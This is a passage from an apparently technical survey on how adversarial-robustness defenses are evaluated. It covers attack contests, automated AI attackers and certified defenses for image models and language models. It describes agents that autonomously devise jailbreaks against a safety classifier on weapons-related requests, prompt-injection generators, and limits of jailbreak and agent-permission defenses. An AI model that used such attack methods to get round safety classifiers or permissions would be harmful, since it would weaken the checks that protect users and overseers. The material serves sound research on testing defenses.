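In an open contest, the author or organizer sets the rules and strangers choose the attacks. Croce and colleagues mention RobustML, a website that collected claims about defenses and relied entirely on volunteers to test them. Volunteers contributed too rarely for the site to give a current picture of the field. After the Sabre dispute, Carlini offered dinner to anyone who broke the next defense against adversarial examples accepted at one of four leading security conferences and sent in the attack before Carlini published one. Carlini thinks that hundreds or even thousands of people could break such defenses and is surprised that dozens aren't competing to do so. Prize money attracts more people, as it did in the $20,000 contest for attacks on language models.

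A prize for a successful attack attracts fewer attackers the stronger the defense looks. For example, a skilled attacker who values three days' work at $1,500 would find a $5,000 prize worth pursuing only if the chance of winning is above 30%. An unclaimed prize may therefore mean only that nobody made a serious attempt. Paying experts for their time avoids this problem and reduces the temptation to stretch the threat model, but it also pays people who give up early.

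An unbroken challenge is stronger evidence for a defense when more people made a serious attempt and were allowed to know more about it. If an organizer reports 500 registrations but not how many people worked on the problem for more than an hour, readers can't judge the effort. Even many attacks can be worthless as evidence if the attackers had limited access, as in the competition that the High-level Guided Denoiser won.

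A standing challenge is more informative, because attackers can build on each other's work and don't have to stop at a deadline. Mądry and colleagues have kept a public leaderboard of attacks on their CIFAR-10 model. When Croce and colleagues looked, the best attack was 0.03 points ahead of the second, which was 0.04 points ahead of the third. Gaps this small suggest that there was little left to find, though they would also occur if all the leading attacks missed the same weaknesses. Croce and colleagues warn that attackers have tested on this model so often that some attacks may be tuned to it.

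### Automated attackers

AI agents may reduce the work needed for independent adaptive attacks. AutoAdvExBench measures how well agents can attack defended image classifiers. An agent receives the defense's code, a working way to run it, 1,000 images and a standard limit on how much it can change each image. It may also receive the paper. It must return altered images that stay within the limit. A defense counts as broken if accuracy falls below half of what it was without an attack. A program can check both the accuracy and the limit, so an agent can't succeed by exceeding the limit.

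In an early version of *AutoAdvExBench*, the agent worked in four stages. Using Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it got 31 of 51 published implementations to run in a usable form, obtained gradients from 22, and succeeded with a single-step attack on 13 and a full PGD attack on 11. Fees for the models tested ranged from $0.51 to $3.74 per defense. In the final version (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025), Claude Opus 4 broke 30% of the published defenses. Several agents together broke 37% of them, and 87% of a second set in which the defenses had been rewritten as clean teaching exercises.

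Those scores are from mid-2025. Agents have since become much better at programming and research, so the 37% is probably far below what they could do now. In *Claudini* (2026), agents started from a library of existing attacks on language models and repeatedly proposed, coded and tested new ones without human help. One of their attacks on an OpenAI safety model succeeded on up to 80% of held-out requests about weapons of mass destruction, compared with at most 50% for the best existing method.

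For now, a successful automated attack is much better evidence about a defense than a failed one. Many of the failures in AutoAdvExBench came from awkward software rather than robust models. In the early version, no agent broke any of the 16 defenses written for an outdated release of TensorFlow, a machine-learning library. Even a success needs checking with the defense's authors, because Carlini and colleagues may have used simplified versions of the defenses or poor settings. They say their results are not definitive breaks.

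Much of the work also goes into getting the code to run. The researchers found 211 sufficiently different defenses with public code but could reproduce only 46 papers. They failed to reproduce most of the others even after several hours of human effort. Authors could remove most of this work by releasing a model that anyone can run.

Even when an attack is automated, someone has to choose which one to use. *AutoDojo* (2026) presents a program that generates prompt injections for testing defenses. On the AgentDyn benchmark, with GPT-4o mini as the agent, it raised the attack success rate against PIGuard from 6.6% to 14.8%. The search by Nasr and colleagues had beaten PIGuard at least 49% of the time. The tasks and models differ, so the attacks alone don't explain the gap, but an author who could pick either one would have a reason to pick AutoDojo, because its lower success rate makes the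 defense look stronger.

When an outsider chooses the tasks, the evaluation can show a loss of usefulness that the attack success rate doesn't measure. AutoDojo had little effect on Progent. But with Progent, the agent completed fewer than 7% of its ordinary tasks on the same benchmark, compared with 46.7% without a defense, so it gave an attacker few opportunities.

Authors can also run an outside attacker and then decide whether its results count. *APEX* (2026), which proposes a defense for language-model agents, discloses that its authors tried AutoDojo on one benchmark and saw little improvement over the original attacks. They left the results out of their reported stress tests because they judged that AutoDojo added little pressure. They limited that conclusion to the attack and model they had tried, but they chose to exclude the results after seeing them. Publishing AutoDojo's successes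 would have shown readers whether it broke any cases that the other attacks missed. An outside attacker removes this choice only if someone other than the author runs it, or if the author commits beforehand to publishing whatever it finds.

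## Do certified defenses remove the choice of attack?

Anyone who tests a defense by attacking it has to choose an attack, and the attack may fail only because it was a poor choice. With a certified defense, a program called a verifier instead tries to prove, for each test image, that no change within the stated limit can alter the model's correct answer. Certified accuracy is the share of test images for which the verifier succeeds.

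An image with a valid proof is robust against every attack in the threat model, including attacks that nobody has invented yet. An image without one may be vulnerable, or the verifier may have run out of time or used too rough a method. Certified accuracy $C$ is therefore a lower bound on true robust accuracy, while accuracy under attack is an upper bound:

$$C(f)\le R(f)\le \hat R_A(f)$$

*CTBENCH* (Mao, Balauca and Vechev, 2024) compared training methods for certified defenses and reported both bounds on robust accuracy. On CIFAR-10, with changes of up to 2 brightness levels, a network trained with MTL-IBP had a certified accuracy of 64.41% and an accuracy under attack of 67.69%, so the true value lies in a range about 3 points wide. A network trained with ordinary adversarial training scored higher under attack, at 72.41%. It may well be the more robust of the two, but this is unproven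 because the verifier could not certify any of the first ten images in 1,000 seconds each.

Reporting both figures also provides a check. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) points out that accuracy under AutoAttack can never be lower than certified accuracy. If the reported figure is lower, either the proof or the attack contains an error.

Certification also gives authors a reason to evaluate their defenses thoroughly. Unlike a weak attack, which makes a defense look more robust, a weak verifier makes it look less robust, so an author who wants a higher certified accuracy has to prove robustness on more inputs.

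### Interval bound propagation

The simplest verifiers use interval bound propagation (IBP). They replace each pixel value with the interval of values an attacker could give it, then calculate an interval for every later number in the network. If a layer computes $Wx+b$ and its inputs lie within $r$ of $c$, its outputs lie within $|W|r$ of $Wc+b$, where $|W|$ contains the absolute values of the weights.

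Mao and colleagues illustrate this with a tiny network that has two inputs, each between −1 and 1:

$$y=2-\max(0,\,x_1+x_2)$$

Let $y$ be the correct class's lead over the only other class. The calculation has three steps:

1. The sum $x_1+x_2$ lies between −2 and 2.
2. Replacing negative values with zero leaves a number between 0 and 2.
3. Subtracting that from 2 gives a lead between 0 and 2.

The wrong class can tie with the correct class but never beat it, and the proof covers every possible input without a search. If the inputs can range from −1.5 to 1.5, the same steps put the correct class's lead between −1 and 2, so the proof fails. It should fail here, because setting both inputs to 1.5 changes the answer.

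IBP can also fail when there is no adversarial example. Suppose a network calculates $\max(0,x_1+x_2)$ in two separate neurons and outputs 1 plus the first result minus the second. The output is always 1 because the two results are equal, but IBP bounds them separately. For inputs between −1 and 1, it gives an output interval from −1 to 3, so it can't certify that the output is always positive.

This looseness grows quickly with the number of layers, so researchers train networks specifically to keep the intervals narrow. This training greatly reduces accuracy on unaltered images. Among networks trained to withstand changes of up to 8 brightness levels, Mao and colleagues' IBP-trained network classified 48.51% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images correctly, compared with 78.71% for an adversarially trained one.

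Stronger verifiers split the problem into cases, such as whether $x_1+x_2$ is positive or negative. Within each case the tiny network is linear, and a verifier that tracks the formulas can show that the two results cancel. The number of cases can grow exponentially with the size of the network, so the author has to set a time limit.

A verifier's time limit can affect a comparison. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) give results for two CIFAR-10 networks in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, the report of an annual contest for verifiers. The tests allowed pixel changes of up to 2 levels and limited the verifier to 1,000 seconds per image. It certified 66.04% of images for the smaller network and 60.28% for the wider one, and ran out of time on another 6.58% and 14.33%, respectively. If all the unfinished images were robust, the totals would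 be 72.62% and 74.61%, so more computation might reverse the ranking. Both published figures would still be valid lower bounds on the share of robust images.

### Randomized smoothing

In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) proved a guarantee that holds for networks of any size or design. Their method turns an ordinary classifier $f$ into a new one, $g$, which makes many copies of the image, adds random Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every pixel of each copy, and returns the class that $f$ chooses most often.

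Suppose $f$ chooses class A for at least a share $p$ of all possible noisy copies. An attacker who changes the image by $\delta$ shifts all the copies by the same amount. Cohen and colleagues worked out which classifier would lose the most votes for A after this shift. It is one whose decision boundary is flat and at right angles to $\delta$, and its share of votes for A falls to

$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p)-\frac{\lVert\delta\rVert_2}{\sigma}\right)$$

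Here $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, and its inverse $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. Class A keeps its majority as long as the $\ell_2$ size of the change is below

$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\underline{p})$$

where $\underline{p}$ is a lower bound on the true share. Nobody can test every noisy copy, so the author estimates this bound by sampling. Cohen and colleagues used 100 copies to guess the winning class, then 100,000 fresh ones to calculate a lower confidence bound on its share. They allowed a failure probability $\alpha$ of 0.001. If the bound is no higher than one half, the procedure certifies nothing.

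When all $n$ copies agree, the lower bound is $\alpha^{1/n}$. For $\sigma=0.5$ and $\alpha=0.001$, the certified radius depends on the sample as follows:

| Noisy copies | All agree | 90% agree |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.23 | 0.56 |
| 100,000 | 1.91 | 0.63 |

An author who saves computation by using 1,000 copies reports a smaller radius, which weakens the claim without making it false.

P-hacking is still possible because each certificate has up to a 0.1% chance of being false. If an author certifies the same image 20 times with new noise and keeps the largest radius, that chance rises to as much as 2%. With 1,000 repetitions, it could reach 63%. Adding samples until the radius looks good also invalidates the stated failure probability. Psychology's remedy of choosing the sample size in advance and running the procedure once works well here.

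Certifying an image by sampling is slow. Cohen and colleagues needed 110 seconds for each ImageNet image, so they certified only 500. Their best-known result, 49% certified accuracy at a radius of 0.5, therefore has a margin of error of about 4 percentage points. *Accelerated Smoothing* (2024) tried to avoid sampling by predicting each radius. For about a fifth of test images, the predicted radius was larger than the sampled one, by around 30% on average. Some of those images may be robust out to the predicted radius, but the prediction is only an estimate and doesn't guarantee it.

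### The noise level and the norm

An author who uses smoothing still chooses the noise level. More noise allows larger certified radii but makes the images harder to classify. Sun, Mao and colleagues (2024), in *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing*, give the certified accuracy of CIFAR-10 models trained on noisy images. The last row takes the best result at each radius:

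| Noise level | Radius 0 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 81.3% | 50.0% | 32.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.5 | 68.7% | 45.7% | 34.0% | 23.7% | 0.0% |
| 1.0 | 51.5% | 36.5% | 29.4% | 23.8% | 6.0% |
| Best at each radius | 81.3% | 50.0% | 34.0% | 23.8% | 6.0% |

The last row describes no single model. A reader could take it to mean that one classifier is right 81.3% of the time on unaltered images and still has some certified robustness at 2.0, but the model behind the first figure has no certified robustness even at 1.0. (The zeros come from the sampling limit. With 100,000 copies, no radius can exceed about 3.8 times the noise level, so they don't mean that anyone found adversarial examples.)

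Cohen and colleagues presented their main ImageNet results this way and stated the noise level for each. Sun and colleagues recommend the practice because, they argue, a developer first decides which radius matters and then builds the best model for it. This is sensible for comparing training methods, but someone who wants to know what a particular model can withstand needs a single row of results. *Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression* (2026) reports each method at one noise level for all radii, though that level was chosen by adding up the same results that the paper reports.

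The choice of norm matters more than the noise level. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, and changing them all by 8 brightness levels moves it an $\ell_2$ distance of

$$\sqrt{3072}\times\frac{8}{255}\approx 1.74$$

An $\ell_2$ certificate therefore needs a radius of about 1.74 to cover the usual $\ell_\infty$ limit. At 1.75, the best model in Sun and colleagues' tables has a certified accuracy of 23.1%, while networks that Mao and colleagues certified directly for the $\ell_\infty$ limit reach about 35%. Smoothing achieves higher certified accuracy at a radius of 0.5, but an attacker who changes every value is then covered only up to 2.3 levels per value.

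Cohen and colleagues showed that no proof can extend the guarantee using the vote shares alone, because for any change larger than the certified radius, some classifier with the same shares would give a different answer.

Norm limits also leave out many attacks. *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (Akhtar, Mian and colleagues, 2021) mentions visible patches placed on part of an image, and entirely new images that people recognize but the model gets wrong. Someone who relies on a certified classifier may not realize that the proof doesn't cover these attacks.

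### Average certified radius

Many papers on smoothing summarize their results with the average certified radius, which counts misclassified images as zero. This average equals the area under the curve of certified accuracy against radius. Like the area under any robustness curve, it favors models that withstand very large changes to a few images.

Sun and colleagues show how far this can go. They compare two classifiers on data split evenly between two classes, with a noise level of 1. The first always gives the same answer. The second is right on 90% of the noisy copies of every image. Their average certified radii are:

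| Noisy copies | Always the same answer | Right on 90% of copies |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.565 | 0.544 |
| 100 | 0.750 | 0.756 |
| 200 | 0.913 | 0.909 |

The ranking of the two classifiers reverses twice as the number of copies grows, and the useless classifier always ranks first beyond 200 copies. Each certificate is valid, since a classifier that ignores its input is perfectly stable. But an author could put either classifier first by choosing the number of copies.

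The average also rewards improvement on easy images. At a noise level of 1, raising the correct class's share of votes from 99% to 99.9% adds about 0.7 to an image's radius, the same as raising it from 0% to 76%. Sun and colleagues exploited this by discarding hard images during training and concentrating on easy ones, and achieved the highest average certified radius yet on CIFAR-10. At a noise level of 0.5, their model scored 0.760, against 0.562 for plain training on noisy images, but its accuracy without an attack was 59.3%, against 68.7%. Its certified accuracy was better at large radii (38.9% against 23.7% at 1.0), so the higher average reflects a real trade-off.

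Sun and colleagues reviewed 13 smoothing papers and found that seven claimed the best results based on average certified radius, without improving certified accuracy at every radius. An author can report valid proofs and still choose the summary that makes a method look best.

### Unequal tuning

An author who certifies a defense can't rely on a weak attack, but can still compare a carefully tuned method with badly tuned competitors. Mao and colleagues found that papers on certified training often copied older methods' results from earlier papers, which had used different verifiers and time limits. The team retrained the main methods with the same network and verifier, tuned them all systematically, and corrected errors in how earlier code handled batch normalization, a step that rescales a network's internal values.

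Nearly every method improved, and the older ones often improved most. These are certified accuracies on Tiny ImageNet, with changes of up to 1 brightness level:

| Method | As published | Retuned |
|---|---|---|
| IBP | 17.87% | 19.82% |
| CROWN-IBP | 17.93% | 22.14% |
| SABR | 20.46% | 20.96% |
| TAPS | 20.82% | 21.58% |
| STAPS | 22.16% | 22.31% |
| MTL-IBP | 26.09% | 27.73% |

Retuning put CROWN-IBP ahead of TAPS, which it had trailed by almost 3 points. Mao, who led the retuning, had also led the development of TAPS and STAPS, so this result went against Mao's own earlier work. On CIFAR-10 with changes of up to 8 levels, the best newer method's lead over plain IBP shrank from 0.47 points to 0.13, or 13 test images. MTL-IBP kept a large lead on Tiny ImageNet, so not all of the reported progress came from poor tuning.

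Mao and colleagues say that earlier researchers under-tuned older methods to make new ones look effective. Their experiments show that the older methods were under-tuned, but not why. Researchers may have copied published figures because that takes much less work than retraining a network. A later paper, *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026), measures its improvements against both published results and retuned competitors, so readers can see how much the choice of baseline matters.

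### False certificates

Some certificates have been wrong, and one cause is rounding. Most proofs assume exact arithmetic, but computers store numbers with limited precision, so the result can depend on the hardware and the order of operations. For example, $2^{24}+1-2^{24}$ equals 0 in single precision and 1 in double precision. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, built networks that detect such differences and behave maliciously only on certain systems, and these networks misled every verifier tested. *Getting a-Round Guarantees* (2022) used rounding errors to find adversarial examples inside certified radii, even for linear models, where an exact formula gives the distance to the decision boundary.

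Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, tested how much this matters for ordinary networks. The certifier in question uses a Lipschitz constant, a limit on how fast a network's output can change as its input changes. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, a review of such methods, give the basic calculation. If the winning class leads by a margin $m$ and the network's scores have Lipschitz constant $L$, no change with an $\ell_2$ size below

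$$\frac{m}{L\sqrt{2}}$$

can alter the answer. With $L=1$ and a lead of 0.7, the certified radius is about 0.5.

Murray found false certificates for three ordinarily trained networks, even though other researchers had formally verified the certifier's code. These false certificates appeared only at radii of about two millionths or less. A search among real test images found none at the radii researchers normally use.

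Murray then tampered with the networks by adding a huge constant inside each one and subtracting its effect later. The two steps cancel in exact arithmetic, but in practice they leave large rounding errors. The altered MNIST network still classified 98.33% of test images correctly, and the certifier approved 9,549 of the 10,000 images. Murray found adversarial examples within the certified radius for 24 of those approved images, and for 204 and 370 images on similar networks trained on pictures of clothing and on CIFAR-10. Rounding is therefore a minor problem when an author certifies an honestly trained network, but a serious one for anyone who accepts a network and its certificates from an untrusted supplier.

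Verifiers can also contain programming errors. *SoundnessBench* (2024) tests for them using networks with adversarial examples deliberately hidden from standard attacks. A verifier that certifies robustness where such an example exists must be wrong, and the test exposed bugs in leading verifiers. The binarization test checks attacks in a similar way. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) reports that the 2025 contest included a set of the SoundnessBench problems.

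In the 2026 contest, eight of the 13 verifiers gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked a required counterexample. The winner had one such answer among more than 3,000 solved problems, while an early prototype had 955. The organizers usually don't know the right answer beforehand, so they catch a false proof only if another verifier finds a counterexample. Ladner and colleagues hope to eventually require verifiers to output their proofs, which others could check.

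Until then, an author's choice of verifier matters. An author can legitimately run several verifiers and count an image as certified if any of them succeeds, which mirrors the worst-case rule for attacks. But one faulty verifier could then certify any number of vulnerable images. Running a strong attack on every certified image is an easy precaution, although it exposes a false certificate only if the attack finds an adversarial example for that image.

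### The gap between proof and attack

For networks trained to be certified, the two bounds on robust accuracy are now close together. The difficulty is that these networks are much less accurate than the best uncertified ones. Mao and colleagues' results for one small network design on CIFAR-10 show both:

| Training | Limit (levels) | No attack | Under attack | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | 2 | 88.67% | 72.41% | about 0% |
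| MTL-IBP | 2 | 78.82% | 67.69% | 64.41% |
| Adversarial | 8 | 78.71% | 35.93% | about 0% |
| MTL-IBP | 8 | 54.28% | 36.02% | 35.41% |

At 8 levels, the certified network matches the adversarially trained one under attack, but its accuracy on unaltered images is 24 points lower. EDAC, a newer form of adversarial training, reached 42.48% under attack with the same network design. The top model on RobustBench reaches 73.71%, but it uses a much larger network that current verifiers cannot certify.

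Progress since then has been slow. The best network of this kind in Ladner and colleagues' 2026 report has a certified accuracy of 35.49% at 8 levels, almost the same as before, although accuracy without an attack has risen to 57.19%. At 2 levels, certified accuracy has risen to 66.04%. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* reports that networks designed around a Lipschitz constant have done better at 8 levels, and it left that setting out of its comparison of improvements for this reason.

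An author must therefore choose between about 35% robust accuracy with a proof and about 74% without one. The model without a proof is probably more robust, since AutoAttack has a good record against adversarially trained networks, but that judgment again depends on attacks.

With smoothing, the certified and attack-based bounds on a single model can be far apart. In a test on rotated digits, *Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression* found that its certified radii were on average 3.4 times smaller than the distances at which a search found a damaging change. The certified radii may be too conservative, the search may have missed closer damaging changes, or both. *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (2026) also reports a gap, which widens for larger changes, but it compares $\ell_2$ certificates with $\ell_\infty$ attacks,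 so part of the gap comes from the difference in norms.

### Language models and agents

Certificates for language models are much weaker. Modern language models rely on attention, and Brau and colleagues explain that standard attention has no finite Lipschitz constant. They know of no transformer (a network built on attention) certified at radii comparable to those for older image networks. Smoothing doesn't depend on the network's design, so researchers have adapted it to text.

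SmoothLLM makes $N$ copies of a prompt, changes random characters in each, and takes a majority vote on whether the replies amount to a jailbreak. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) states its guarantee. If each altered copy independently fails to jailbreak the model with probability $\alpha$ (here not the failure probability used above), the whole defense holds with probability

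$$\sum_{t=\lceil N/2\rceil}^{N}\binom{N}{t}\alpha^{t}(1-\alpha)^{N-t}$$

With ten copies and $\alpha=0.8$, this is 99.4%. But the value of $\alpha$ depends on the assumption that an attack always fails once at least $k$ of its characters have changed. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) argues that this rarely holds, because attacks lose their effect gradually as more characters change. It uses a weaker assumption instead, based on measurements of two attacks, GCG and PAIR. The choice of attack therefore still affects the guarantee, which depends on how well those two represent the attacks a real attacker would use. The guarantee does not cover a prompt designed to survive spelling mistakes.

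Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*, limit how much of the prompt an attacker can change instead of assuming how the attack behaves. Their defense removes random parts of the prompt, while protecting a fixed portion, and combines the model's answers. A simplified version shows why this can work. Suppose a defense keeps 10 words at random from a 100-word prompt in which an attacker has altered $r$ words. The chance that it keeps none of the altered words is

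$$\frac{\binom{100-r}{10}}{\binom{100}{10}}$$

An attack that alters five words can influence at most 42% of the votes. If more than 92% of the votes on the original prompt were for refusing, a majority will still be for refusing after the attack. An attack that alters seven words can influence more than half of the votes, so even a unanimous vote to refuse the original prompt doesn't guarantee that the model will refuse the altered one.

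Cheng and colleagues report that their defense cut the success rate of gradient-based attacks on Llama 3 from 84.2% to 1.2%. They measured these rates by running attacks, so the rates are not certified. The certificate covers only a limited number of changes to a prompt, whereas people who jailbreak language models usually write whole prompts from scratch. *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence* (2026) addresses another gap, which is that an attacker can spread a request over several messages.

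For agents, a guarantee can come from restricting actions instead of proving anything about the model. If ordinary code blocks every payment to an account that isn't on a fixed list, no prompt injection can make the agent pay anyone else. Establishing this requires no choice of attack, but the code must be correct and nothing the attacker writes can be allowed to change the list. Progent lets a language model update its permissions, so its guarantee depends on the model making safe updates. Even a fixed list doesn't stop an attacker from getting the agent to misuse a permitted action, such as by paying an approved supplier twice.
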